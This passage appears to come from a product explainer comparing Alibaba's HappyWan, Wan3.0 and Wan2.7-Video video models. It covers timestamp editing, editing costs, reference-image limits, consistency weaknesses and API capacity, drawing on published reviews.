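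Timestamp editing is meant to make such failures easier to fix. The customer specifies which seconds to change, and the rest should stay the same. Reviewers at ifanr asked HappyWan to replace a glass of iced water with a white mug in a video of a young man and a cat. They reported that it recalculated the reflections and the shadow on the table and changed nothing outside the specified five seconds. That is encouraging, but they tested one clip and don't describe measuring the difference.

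This would remove the need to cut the clip by hand for the singer's new answer, if HappyWan accepts the whole scene. Neither IT之家 nor ifanr gives a maximum length for clips to be edited.

Editing may not be cheap, either. The standard version charges the same rate for input and output. If Alibaba bills the entire clip rather than only the marked seconds, one edit to a 45-second video at 720p costs 54 yuan, twice as much as generating it again. Prime charges 40% less for input than for output, so the same edit would cost

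45 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.54 = 64.8 yuan

Prime is therefore 50% more expensive than the standard version for generating a video, but only 20% more for editing one.

The limit is 70 references, but TMTPost's *阿里HappyWan45秒的胜利，和视频模型算不过来的账* cites a tester who found that results began to drift with more than 30. The tester also found that complicated fights were still unstable. In another test, an extra in a scene with seven people added a laugh that wasn't in the script. ifanr had better results when it filled the reference slots for a trailer set in ten different worlds. The traveller and her pocket watch stayed consistent, though some transitions looked rushed.

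Alibaba says spatial consistency is still a weakness, including where characters stand after a cut. Wan2.7 had the same problem in MSAVBench. Alibaba suggests supplying a sketch, a diagram of the characters' positions or a rough 3D animation. This gives customers more control, but they have to do part of the director's planning by hand.

None of these later models produces video above 1080p. Users still have to assemble a film longer than 45 seconds from several clips, and TMTPost estimates that a two- to three-minute episode of a short drama would take three or four clips.

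### Whether Wan2.7-Video is still on sale

Wan2.7-Video stayed on sale after Wan3.0 arrived. Alibaba's price list from September or later includes all four models, and an Alibaba Cloud product page gives prices for the June snapshot of reference-to-video. It isn't confirmed whether all four remained available after HappyWan's release, but the launch notices from IT之家 and Yicai don't mention withdrawing them.

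Customers might stay with Wan2.7 because it costs less than Wan3.0 or HappyWan at 1080p and allows the combinations of frames, clips and recordings that Wan3.0 rejects. Capacity may also matter, since TMTPost reports that HappyWan's API runs only five jobs at once, with up to 500 waiting. Wan2.7's published limit is 300 new requests a minute for three of its models, which isn't directly comparable because it doesn't show how many run at once. A company that needs hundreds of short clips a day would benefit from testing both queues before switching.
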